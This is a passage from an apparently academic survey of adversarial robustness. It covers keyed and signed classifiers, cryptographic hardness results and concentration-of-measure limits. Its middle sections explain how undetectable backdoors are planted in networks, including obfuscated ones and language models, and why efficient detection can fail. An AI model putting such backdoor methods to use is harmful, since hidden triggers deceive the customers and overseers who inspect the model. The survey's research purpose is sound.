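A key can also control who can use the classifier. Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues (2021) combine a key with cryptographic obfuscation in *Encrypted-Input Obfuscation of Image Classifiers*. The party that obfuscates the program shares a key with the party that encrypts the images, and the program accepts only encrypted images. This prevents someone who steals the program from finding out how it classifies images of their choice, which ordinary obfuscation can't do. They can read and run the code, but they can't encrypt the images.

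Di Crescenzo and colleagues prove that their classifier is secure against both attackers who inspect the code and attackers who only run it, assuming that secure symmetric encryption exists. This is a much weaker assumption than general obfuscation requires. But the proof applies to a simple classifier designed for the purpose. Its accuracy is well above chance but somewhat below that of methods such as nearest-neighbour comparison, which labels an image by finding similar ones in the training set.

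The protection also doesn't cover changes made to an image before it is encrypted. A camera that encrypts everything it photographs will encrypt an adversarial image too. If the attacker can see how the system responds, they have query access again, limited only by how many pictures they can show the camera. If they can't, they can still try adversarial examples made with another model.

### Tests by outsiders

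Nearly all the favourable results for keyed classifiers come from their inventors. Rusu and colleagues independently tested block shuffling with an attack adapted to it, and reduced its robust accuracy to zero without querying the model under its real key. No keyed defence is known to have passed an independent adaptive test in which the attacker could query it. No later attack on LINAC is known, though one may exist.

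The experiment would be easy to run, at least for LINAC. Rusu and colleagues make no claim that their classifier is robust, and they published its code, its weights and, in an appendix, the key. An outsider could measure how LINAC holds up against thousands of queries answered under the real key, then attack it again using the key. These results would tighten the limits on Q and W respectively, and a large gap between the two results would be the first good evidence that secrecy protects this classifier.

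## What cryptography proves about hiding adversarial examples

Few of the keyed classifiers in the previous section have a security proof, and experiments cannot show that a defence will withstand untried attacks. Cryptographers can prove this, at least for tasks and networks they design themselves. They have built a classifier that has adversarial examples, but finding them is infeasible even for an attacker who can read all of its code. With the same tools, a dishonest developer can plant adversarial examples that nobody else can find.

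### Robustness as a game

Cryptographers usually define security as a game between a challenger and an attacker. Garg and colleagues define robust learning in this way:

1. The challenger trains a classifier h on random examples of the task.
2. The challenger draws a new example, an input x with its correct label y, and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query h and draw more examples, then returns an input x′.

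An attacker who changes x to x′ wins if x′ differs from x in at most b places and h mislabels it. If h instead refuses to label x′ because it looks tampered with, the attacker doesn't win. An attacker who returns x unchanged wins if h mislabels it or refuses to label it. Without this rule, a classifier that refused to label every input would count as perfectly robust.

A classifier has computational robustness if no efficient attacker wins the game noticeably more often than a stated rate. "Efficient" means the size of the attacker's program grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The challenger is efficient too, so anyone who has broken such a classifier can prove it by winning the game.

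### Signing every input

The construction by Garg and colleagues relies on digital signatures. A signer creates two matching keys, keeps the signing key private and publishes the verification key. The signer can use the signing key to sign any message. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but forging one for a new message is infeasible without the signing key.

Garg and colleagues start with any classification task and any classifier g that has adversarial examples. They then create a new task in which each input has three parts:

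- the original input x, such as an image;
- a short signature of x, made with a fresh signing key;
- the matching verification key, stretched by an error-correcting code so that anyone can recover it even if some of its bits are wrong.

The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs g(x). Otherwise, it rejects the input.

Changing even one bit of the image makes the signature invalid. The attacker could replace the signature, but a new signature for the same image doesn't change g's answer, and forging one for a changed image is infeasible. The attacker could also create their own pair of keys and sign the changed image, but because of the error-correcting code, replacing the verification key would take more changes than the budget allows.

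Suppose the verification key has 256 bits and the signature has 512. The error-correcting code expands the key to 10,000 bits and can repair up to 1,000 errors, and the attacker may change up to 1,000 bits. An efficient attacker can't do anything useful within this limit. An attacker with unlimited time can change up to 488 bits of the image, then try signatures until they find a valid one, which changes at most another 512 bits.

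If g labels 95% of images correctly but changing 488 bits is enough to fool it on every image, E is zero and W is about 95%. No classifier with 95% accuracy can have a larger gap between the two.

The classifier contains no secret, because every input includes its own verification key and nobody needs to keep the signing keys. An attacker with white-box access therefore has no advantage over one with query access, so Q equals W. All of the protection comes from the difficulty of finding adversarial examples (W minus E), and obfuscation would add no protection.

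Garg and colleagues decided against building a single verification key into the classifier, although that would be simpler, because a learner is supposed to work from examples alone. Anyone who could give the learner a key could just as well give it a finished robust classifier.

### A version that always answers

Anyone can make this classifier reject an image by flipping one bit. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but a self-driving car approaching a traffic sign needs an answer. Garg and colleagues therefore built a second task with two labels and no option to reject.

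Here the label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is invalid. Every input contains the same large number of copies of its signature, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. The message also has an error-correcting code, because changing one bit of it would otherwise invalidate every copy.

With 2,000 copies and a budget of 1,000 bits, an attacker can't spoil enough copies to turn a 1 into a 0. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature. An efficient attacker can't forge one, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can find one by trying every possibility. W is therefore close to 100%, while E is 50%, the same as guessing.

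The disadvantage is that this construction no longer protects an existing classifier. Checking signatures is the whole task.

### Why the gap needs hard problems

Both constructions depend on signatures being hard to forge. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, that a noticeable gap between W and E implies that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average. "Hard on average" means that someone can efficiently generate random cases that almost always have a solution, but efficient algorithms almost never find one.

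The proof turns the search for an adversarial example into the problem of finding an input that makes a logical formula true. Someone trains the classifier, draws a test input and writes a formula that is true for exactly those inputs x′ that are within the budget and misclassified. Both conditions are easy to check, so the formula has a manageable size.

Suppose E is 10% and W is 60%. Then 90% of the puzzles have a solution, but an efficient algorithm can solve at most 40% of all puzzles. To widen this gap, the proof combines many puzzles, say 1,000, into one that requires solutions to at least 650. About 900 have a solution, so the combined puzzle is almost certainly solvable. An efficient algorithm can't solve it reliably, because otherwise someone could hide a single puzzle at a random position among 999 others and get it solved more than 40% of the time. Combining many of these larger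 puzzles makes an efficient algorithm's chance of success negligible.

If problems in NP turned out to be easy on average, W and E would be almost equal for every task whose examples are easy to generate. Then no defence of this kind could depend on adversarial examples being hard to find.

Although hard problems exist, a particular search may still be easy. The same formula for an ordinary image network has thousands of variables, yet gradient attacks solve it for nearly every image. Garg and colleagues also cite a proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody about tasks in which the parts of an input are independent. If the budget limits how many parts an attacker may change, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples that change only a small share of them. This result doesn't apply to signed inputs because the signature depends on the rest of the input.

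### Photographs have no signatures

Garg and colleagues leave open whether a natural task such as image classification can have computational robustness. Their construction doesn't settle this question because it requires inputs that include a signature, which ordinary photographs don't have.

Defenders could have cameras sign every picture. This would stop attackers from altering the file later, but the classifier would also reject pictures that someone had innocently cropped or compressed. An attacker could still put an adversarial picture in front of the camera, as with the encrypted-input classifier in the previous section.

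The signature also wouldn't make the network itself more robust. It would protect any program equally well against altered files, and anyone who could get an adversarial image signed could fool the network as easily as before.

Signatures are more promising for documents. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a loan applicant who submits a doctored bank statement that looks valid to a loan officer but misleads the model. It suggests accepting only data that verifiably comes from an authenticated website, which leaves the applicant much less freedom to craft an input. The applicant might still control some of the genuine content, such as the reference text on their own payments.

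### Planting adversarial examples

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use digital signatures to create adversarial examples. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor, a way to change the decision on any application by altering a few minor details. It can then sell approvals by telling applicants, for instance, which final digits to use in the amount they request.

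The company trains the network with an algorithm that also produces a secret backdoor key. A second algorithm uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets a different answer. If the network was right about x, x′ is an adversarial example. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the network from one that an honest developer trained.

The simplest version of the backdoor works for any network. In a CIFAR-10 image, for example, a 512-bit signature fits into the lowest bits of 512 colour values. The developer adds a small circuit that checks whether those bits are a valid signature of the rest of the image. Normally they aren't, and the network's output is unchanged. To activate the backdoor, the developer signs the rest of the image and writes the signature into the lowest bits, which changes no colour value by more than 1/255. The circuit then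 replaces the network's output with whatever the developer wants.

Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an image on which the original and the backdoored network differ, so accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor. Seeing other people's backdoored images doesn't help, because each signature is valid for only one image. But a tester who can read the code may notice the circuit that checks signatures.

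Suppose the original network was perfectly robust and 95% accurate. The backdoor lowers E from 95% to zero, since every image now has an adversarial example. W stays at about 95% for attackers without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the construction by Garg and colleagues is similar, in that adversarial examples exist but an efficient attacker can't find them. The backdoored network is more dangerous because its developer still has the signing key.

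### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester with all the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method for networks with one hidden layer:

score = sum over neurons of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The sign of the score determines the label. An honest developer draws the first-layer weights gᵢ at random, leaves them as they are and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest one draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding the backdoor key to x moves the value in every neuron's brackets by about one half, plus or minus a whole number. A cosine changes sign when its input moves by half a cycle:

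cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Every neuron's output therefore changes sign, and so does the score.

Telling these weights from honestly trained ones is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems whose difficulty cryptographers already rely on. Proof that the developer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data wouldn't help a customer unless it also showed that the random numbers used were really random.

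The backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an image before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. It is also unclear whether this backdoor would survive in an ordinary deep network, where training changes every layer. The signature backdoor can survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can rewrite any network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gradient descent does not change.

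### What this means for certificates

Researchers would like a test that certifies whether any given network has adversarial examples. In the conference version of their paper, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors rule out any efficient test of this kind. Suppose some training method always produced perfectly robust networks, but a dishonest developer could add a backdoor that no tester could detect. A test that was always right would approve the honest networks and reject the backdoored ones, so it would detect a backdoor that was supposed to be undetectable.

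A more cautious test could still exist, one that never approves a vulnerable network but sometimes rejects a robust one. For this training method, though, it would have to reject almost every honestly trained network, because it couldn't distinguish them from the backdoored ones. This argument requires a backdoor that stays hidden from testers who have the weights, and the 2022 paper provides one only for special networks with one hidden layer.

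Users can also disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the network's output over random points around the input. Nearby inputs have almost the same surroundings, so their averages are almost equal. This works for any network whose output is a number within a fixed range, even a maliciously designed one, as long as the averaging distance is much larger than the change the backdoor needs. But averaging over a larger distance makes the output less accurate, and a developer who knows the distance can build a backdoor that uses larger changes.

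### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

The 2022 paper did not settle whether a backdoor could be both invisible in the code and impossible to copy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* constructs one that works for any training method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release.

| Backdoor | Training method | Hidden from testers with the weights? | Can others copy it from examples? |
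|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any | No | No |
| Altered random weights (2022) | Random Fourier features | Yes | Yes |
| Obfuscated network (2024) | Any, followed by obfuscation | Yes | No |

Indistinguishability obfuscation hides the difference between two programs only if they compute the same function, and a backdoored network computes a slightly different function from the honest one. The standard cryptographic workaround starts by adding a check to the honest network that feeds part of the input into a pseudorandom generator and compares the result with a stored number r. If r is truly random and long enough, almost certainly no input will produce it. The check then never succeeds, so the network still computes the same function and obfuscation hides the check's presence.

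Now the developer replaces r with the generator's output for a secret seed. Nobody can tell this number from a random one, but an input that contains the seed will pass the check and activate the backdoor. If the check also requires a signature, people who see a backdoored input can't reuse its seed in another input.

The paper extends the idea to language models. Text has no spare low bits to hold a signature, so the construction uses steganography to hide the signature in ordinary-looking text.

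Obfuscating a useful network is still impractical. These results show that if obfuscation kept attackers from finding adversarial examples, it would also keep a customer from finding out whether the developer had planted any.

### Catching a backdoor as someone uses it

A defender who can't find a backdoor in the code may still be able to recognise an input that activates it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Paul Christiano and three colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, studies this as another game:

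1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
2. The challenger draws a random input from the distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class that differs from f at the trigger and on at most a tiny share r of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

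The defender has a chance only if the trigger is random, because attackers who could choose it freely could make the two cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best defender fails with a probability roughly proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by r, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. Linear classifiers with 3,072 input features have a VC dimension of 3,073, so the defence works for them if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 3,073.

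A rarer backdoor is easier to catch. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. If the backdoor is rare, these inputs almost certainly miss it, so the new function will probably give the original answer at the trigger. The defender repeats this several times with new random inputs and reports a backdoor if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on the input being checked.

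The same method runs efficiently for any class that has an efficient learning algorithm. For decision trees, the defender doesn't need to learn anything. A decision tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random string of bits has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep. If the trigger reached a shallower leaf in both the original and backdoored trees, the trees would disagree on at least one input in 2³⁸. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs than that must therefore send the trigger to a deep leaf in at least one of the trees. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original tree, so it usually reaches one in the backdoored tree, and the defender only has to flag inputs that do.

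If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose one-bit outputs look random to anyone without its key. In the backdoored copy, the attacker removes just enough of the key to make the output at the trigger impossible to compute, then hard-codes the opposite output there. Obfuscation hides this special case, and the false output looks as random as the true one, so an efficient defender can do barely better than guessing.

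Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all of them. Networks from ordinary training could still be easier to defend. The positive results assume a random trigger. Their guarantee doesn't cover the signature backdoor, because a developer with a signing key makes triggers by altering inputs, and these need not resemble random draws.

The paper also describes 2024 work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan on repairing a model's answers instead of detecting triggers. Their defender can only query the suspect model and must produce labels that are accurate on average. They found efficient methods for functions that are close to linear functions or polynomials, which are much simpler than deep networks.

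### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

The results so far concern particular constructions. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved a theorem about every learning task for which some program of limited size can learn an accurate classifier. Each such task must allow at least one of three things. The definitions involve two players, Alice and Bob, and a target error rate δ:

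- A watermark: Alice trains an accurate model and gives it to Bob along with some test inputs. Bob can't tell these inputs from ordinary data, and he gets more than 2δ of them wrong. Someone with more computing power could train a model from scratch and answer them correctly. Bob's errors therefore reveal that he is using Alice's model.
- An adversarial defence: Bob trains an accurate model and gives it to Alice, who sends him inputs. Bob either gets at most 7δ of them wrong or raises an alarm, and he must not raise one for ordinary data.
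- A transferable attack: Alice sends inputs without ever seeing Bob's model. Bob can't tell them from ordinary data, and he gets more than 2δ of them wrong however he trained his model, unless he has more computing power than Alice.

The proof uses a game between Alice, who tries to plant a watermark, and Bob, who tries to remove it. Each can use any program up to a certain size, so both have a best strategy, which may involve choosing among programs at random. If Bob's best strategy succeeds often enough, he can turn it into a defence by running it alongside his own model and raising an alarm when the two give different answers too often. If it doesn't, Alice has either a watermark or a transferable attack.

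In this theorem, the defence needs roughly the square of the attacker's computing budget, so a defender may need a million steps against an attacker who can run 1,000. As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues suggest that if a defence with the squared budget fails, the task may allow transferable attacks.

The defence protects Bob's model even though Alice has a full copy of it, so the protection doesn't come from secrecy. Secrecy doesn't stop a transferable attack either, because Alice can carry it out without seeing the model.

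### An attack inside encrypted data

Głuch and colleagues constructed a task where an attack can look like ordinary data and still fool everyone. A hidden line through the centre divides a circle in half, and the task is to say which side a point is on. Half of the inputs show the point openly, and the other half contain it in encrypted form.

The task uses fully homomorphic encryption, so Bob can train a classifier on the unencrypted points and run it on the encrypted ones to get encrypted answers.

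Alice learns roughly where the line is from the open points. She then picks a point close to the line, where mistakes are most likely, and encrypts it. Encryption keeps Bob from noticing that her points crowd around the line. Half the time, Alice sends open random points to match the usual mixture of open and encrypted points.

Let δ be 1%. In the proof, Bob's budget is too small to get his overall error below about 10δ², or 0.1%. His errors all lie near the line, in the region where Alice picks her encrypted points. That region covers about 1% of the circle, so he gets about 10% of her encrypted points wrong. Only half of her inputs are encrypted, so his error rate on all of them is about 5%, well above the 2% the definition requires. Alice needs a budget of only about 1/δ to attack any Bob with a budget up to about 1/δ².

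This task falls slightly outside the main theorem, because encryption is random and each encrypted input has many correct answers. Głuch and colleagues also proved that some cryptography is unavoidable, because any task with a transferable attack yields two very different sources of data that no efficient test can tell apart. Simple tasks, where the functions to be learned have a limited VC dimension, don't allow such attacks, because a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

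Nobody knows which of the three options applies to image classification. Unlike the usual definitions of adversarial examples, these let Alice change an input by any amount but require her inputs to look like ordinary data. An image with faint adversarial noise might fail that requirement, in which case a detector would count as a successful defence. The detector in the 2018 survey by Athalye and colleagues was easy to fool, but the theorem allows Bob any detector within his budget, including ones that nobody has designed.

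Whether Bob can defend himself also depends on when he does his computing. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs tasks in which an attacker can defeat every defence that relies only on a limited amount of training, but can't defeat a defence that does extra computing after receiving the input. Each input contains a stage of a long computation, with a short proof that the stage is genuine, and a correct answer is a later stage. The defender can continue the computation from the stage in the attacker's input, even when that input is encrypted. These tasks also depend on specially constructed encrypted data, so they don't show that extra computing time would protect an image classifier.

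## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Some researchers have used the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to explain why adversarial examples exist. They proved that for some kinds of data, every classifier that makes any errors has an adversarial example near most inputs. Photographs don't appear to meet the theorems' conditions. If they did, E (the share of inputs safe from any attacker) would be close to zero for every possible model. Measurements suggest that geometry allows classifiers that are far more robust than the ones people have trained.

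### How a few errors come close to most inputs

In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the probability lies close to any set that isn't extremely small. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. The simplest example is an input made of independent numbers that each follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let μ be the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A classical result, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) use in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, gives a minimum for the share of inputs within L2 distance r of an error:

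share within r of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r)

Here Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If a classifier has 1% error on inputs of 3,072 numbers, at least half of all inputs lie within r = 2.33 of an error, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and Φ(0) is one half. At r = 4.65, the share is at least about 99%. A typical input has a length of √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so these distances are only about 4% and 8% of its length.

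The formula holds however the errors are arranged, because it describes the arrangement that is worst for the attacker. As *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, that arrangement is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the classifier is wrong whenever an input's first number is above 2.33, as it is for 1% of inputs. A typical input has a first number near zero, so the attacker only has to add 2.33 to it. Random noise of the same length would change the first number by about 0.04.

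The distance to an error stays the same as dimensions are added, because the number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. But inputs get longer, so that distance becomes a smaller fraction of an input's length. For a typical input of 300,000 numbers, a distance of 2.33 is only 0.4% of its length.

If the colour values in pictures varied independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a usual L2 budget of 0.5 would correspond to r = 2, and at least 37% of the pictures would lie within that distance of an error. But such pictures would be pure static, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.

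### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to decide which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But the researchers then used PGD to search the inner sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

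Gilmer and colleagues also proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10. To double it, the error rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. They trained 60 networks of three designs and measured distances close to this limit, so on this task the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

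The limit doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. A rule that measures a point's distance from the centre and splits the classes at 1.15 is always right, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it. One of the networks, which squared its internal signals, could represent such a rule and learned it from 50 million points. Trained on only a million, the network got well over half of its 500 coefficients wrong, although it still made no errors in 20 million random tests.

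*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which needs less data. It links any two points closer together than a chosen distance. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a distance of 1.5 links the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. The paper argues that this gives a nearly perfect classifier, even under attack, from a modest number of examples. Adversarial examples on the spheres are therefore avoidable, but standard training often fails to avoid them.

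### Theorems for other kinds of data

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space with concentration of measure. If errors make up a fixed share of inputs, such as 1%, at least half of all inputs lie close to an error. Nearly all inputs lie close to that half, so nearly all lie close to an error. In one such space, inputs have n independent parts and the attacker may replace whole parts. Replacing on the order of √n parts is enough, so for 10,000 parts the attacker needs to replace a small multiple of 100.

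This theorem also requires the classifier to make errors, because it counts a changed input as adversarial only if the classifier gets the changed input's true label wrong. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* drops that requirement and counts any change that moves an input out of the class the classifier assigned it. The paper treats each image as a point in a cube, with one dimension for each colour value from 0 to 1. If the classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube, nearly every point in the cube is either outside that class's region or close to its edge. Images of the class can be safe only if they are concentrated in the small part of the cube that lies deep inside the region.

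The formula measures this crowding by U, the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube. The share of the class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε is at least:

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a typing error in the original statement.

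If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and at a budget of 0.5, at least 71% of each class is vulnerable. But a perfect classifier's boundary here is the true boundary between the classes, so an image that crosses it has changed class. The result is a problem for a perfect classifier only if the changed image still belongs to its original class.

The theorem is much weaker for L∞ budgets. Consider a classifier that checks only whether one particular colour value is above 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move that value by at most 0.031. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, only about 6% of images are close enough to the boundary for the attacker to change their class.

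Fawzi and colleagues instead assume that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator turns d independent bell-curve numbers into a picture, and the picture changes by at most L per unit of change in the numbers. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier, over 80% of pictures are within a distance of 2L of a picture that it labels differently. If pictures are scaled to the same typical length as the list of numbers, about √d, then with L = 1 this distance is 20% of a picture's length for d = 100, but only 2% for d = 10,000.

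### Whether hiding the model would help

These theorems limit only E. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* lists computational difficulty, including the "obscurity of the classifier function", among the ways a model could escape attack in practice.

For some data, geometry also lets attackers find adversarial examples efficiently. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends the previous section's efficient attack on inputs with independent parts to any classifier whose error rate is not negligible. W, the share of inputs safe from efficient white-box attackers, is therefore low as well for such data.

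Fawzi and colleagues also proved that the same adversarial change can fool two accurate classifiers. If the classifiers disagree on 2% of generated pictures, the share of pictures guaranteed to have a change that fools both is only 4 percentage points lower than the share guaranteed for a single classifier. This helps explain why transfer attacks can work on a hidden network. But the proof shows only that a common change exists, and an attacker who has one of the two networks may instead find a change that doesn't fool the other.

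### Photographs are not spread out

The cube theorem would apply to photographs only if U were small. If every colour value in a class of CIFAR-10 images stayed within half its possible range, the class would fit into a box with 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, so U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The formula would then guarantee nothing until the budget reached about 26, nearly half the cube's longest diagonal.

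Adding more pixels doesn't necessarily make a task less robust. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* enlarges MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. With 2 × 2 blocks, each image has four times as many pixels and twice the L2 norm. The paper proves that the best possible classifier then tolerates an L2 change exactly twice as large, so the limit stays the same relative to the image's norm. In the paper's experiments, adversarially trained networks followed this pattern, while ordinary ones became easier to fool as the images grew.

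An MNIST digit enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels has 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, yet networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this partly to CIFAR-10's photographs varying more, which spreads them out and lowers U. It doesn't estimate U for either dataset, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

### How much robustness the data allows

Several groups have measured concentration in real image collections. They look for a set of images that could contain all of a classifier's errors and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. The fewer other images there are that close to the set, the more robustness the data is known to allow.

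Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST. It held 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3, so the network's errors were about five times closer than they had to be.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for estimating concentration, with a proof that the estimates approach the true value as the number of samples and the complexity of the sets increase. In most settings, it found a large gap between the limit that concentration places on robustness and the robustness of the best trained models. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found better sets. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 5% error, the earlier method had found an error set with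 18.1% of images in or near it, while the new method found one with 6.3%. A classifier that made errors only on the new set would have a robust accuracy of 93.7%, close to its 95% accuracy without an attack. The paper concludes that concentration is "not an important factor" in the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets.

That calculation uses a hypothetical classifier that gives the true label everywhere outside the chosen error set, and the paper notes that such a classifier may not be learnable. Real classifiers tend to fail on images that people find ambiguous, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) allows only error sets made up of such images. This restriction lowered the estimated limit on CIFAR-10 in every setting tested, so 93.7% may be too optimistic for a realistic classifier.

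Fawzi and colleagues used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 and reached a similar conclusion about existing networks. Their theorem implies that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by changes of at most 10% of an image's length. Changes of 0.02% were enough for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The theorem may overstate the achievable robustness because its smoothness condition is conservative, but the 50- to 500-fold gap leaves a lot of the networks' vulnerability unexplained.

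### Small regions with gaps between them

In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were about 0.21 apart in L∞, or 54 brightness steps. Attacks are usually limited to changes of 8 steps. A classifier that gave every picture the label of its nearest training image would therefore still label every training image correctly after any change of less than 27 steps.

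That proves a robust classifier exists for the collected images, but that classifier may be useless on new ones. Labelling each new CIFAR-10 photograph by its nearest training image is right well under half the time. The closest pair in a finite collection also doesn't show how close two classes can come among all possible photographs.

In 2023, Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal proved general conditions under which a robust classifier can exist. According to the summary by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a region whose share of the space shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two tiny regions can still touch. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

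Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the first condition on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. Around each class, they drew the smallest box aligned with the directions in which its images varied. For an average class of seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the box filled about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume, and the share shrank further at higher resolutions. For boxes this small, the cube theorem guarantees nothing at realistic perturbation budgets.

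These volumes are rough because the seed collection has only 300 photographs per class. The researchers made at least 30,000 images from them by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering them, but a box around copies of so few photographs probably misses much of the real variety. They also didn't measure the gaps between classes, which they call generally intractable for real images. Adversarial examples could therefore still be unavoidable, even though this result removes the proof that they are.

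### The comparison with human vision

As the first section noted, human vision suggests that a robust classifier exists. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier, including people. They point out that if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large number of independent inputs.

Adversarial changes can sometimes influence people too. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people images altered to fool several neural networks, each for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people choose the wrong class more often. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at pairs of altered pictures for as long as they wanted and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more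 than 2 steps. But the bias was slight, and people could still see what both pictures showed.

Human vision is also much harder to attack than a network. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain or ask someone to label 100,000 versions of a picture, so experiments on people use transfer attacks. Resistance to those attacks provides little evidence about E or W. Comparing people with networks is partly circular too, because people's judgements define the correct labels. If a small change made most people see a different object, researchers would probably say the picture's class had changed.

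### What happens at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured how vulnerability changes with resolution. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks using four architectures, with and without defences. For each network, they used a PGD attack to find the smallest change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust network at each size, converted from the paper's mean squared errors.

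| Pictures | Typical change per colour value, 64 × 64 | Typical change per colour value, 400 × 400 | L2 distance, 64 × 64 | L2 distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At higher resolution, a fainter change was enough to fool the networks, but the total L2 distance rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. This is more than under the bell-curve formula, where the distance would have stayed the same for a given error rate. It is less than the factor of 6.25 that a classifier at the geometric limit would have tolerated if the larger pictures had been enlarged copies of the small ones.

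The researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks' architecture causes the trend. A simple argument counts against an unavoidable geometric limit. A classifier for large pictures could first average neighbouring pixels to shrink them to 64 × 64, then use the robust network for small pictures. Averaging never increases the typical change per colour value, so this classifier should tolerate changes about as visible as those the small network tolerates. It would lose some accuracy, because the networks for small pictures usually classified fewer unaltered images correctly. The argument depends on accurate distance measurements, and a stronger attack might find shorter distances for the small networks.

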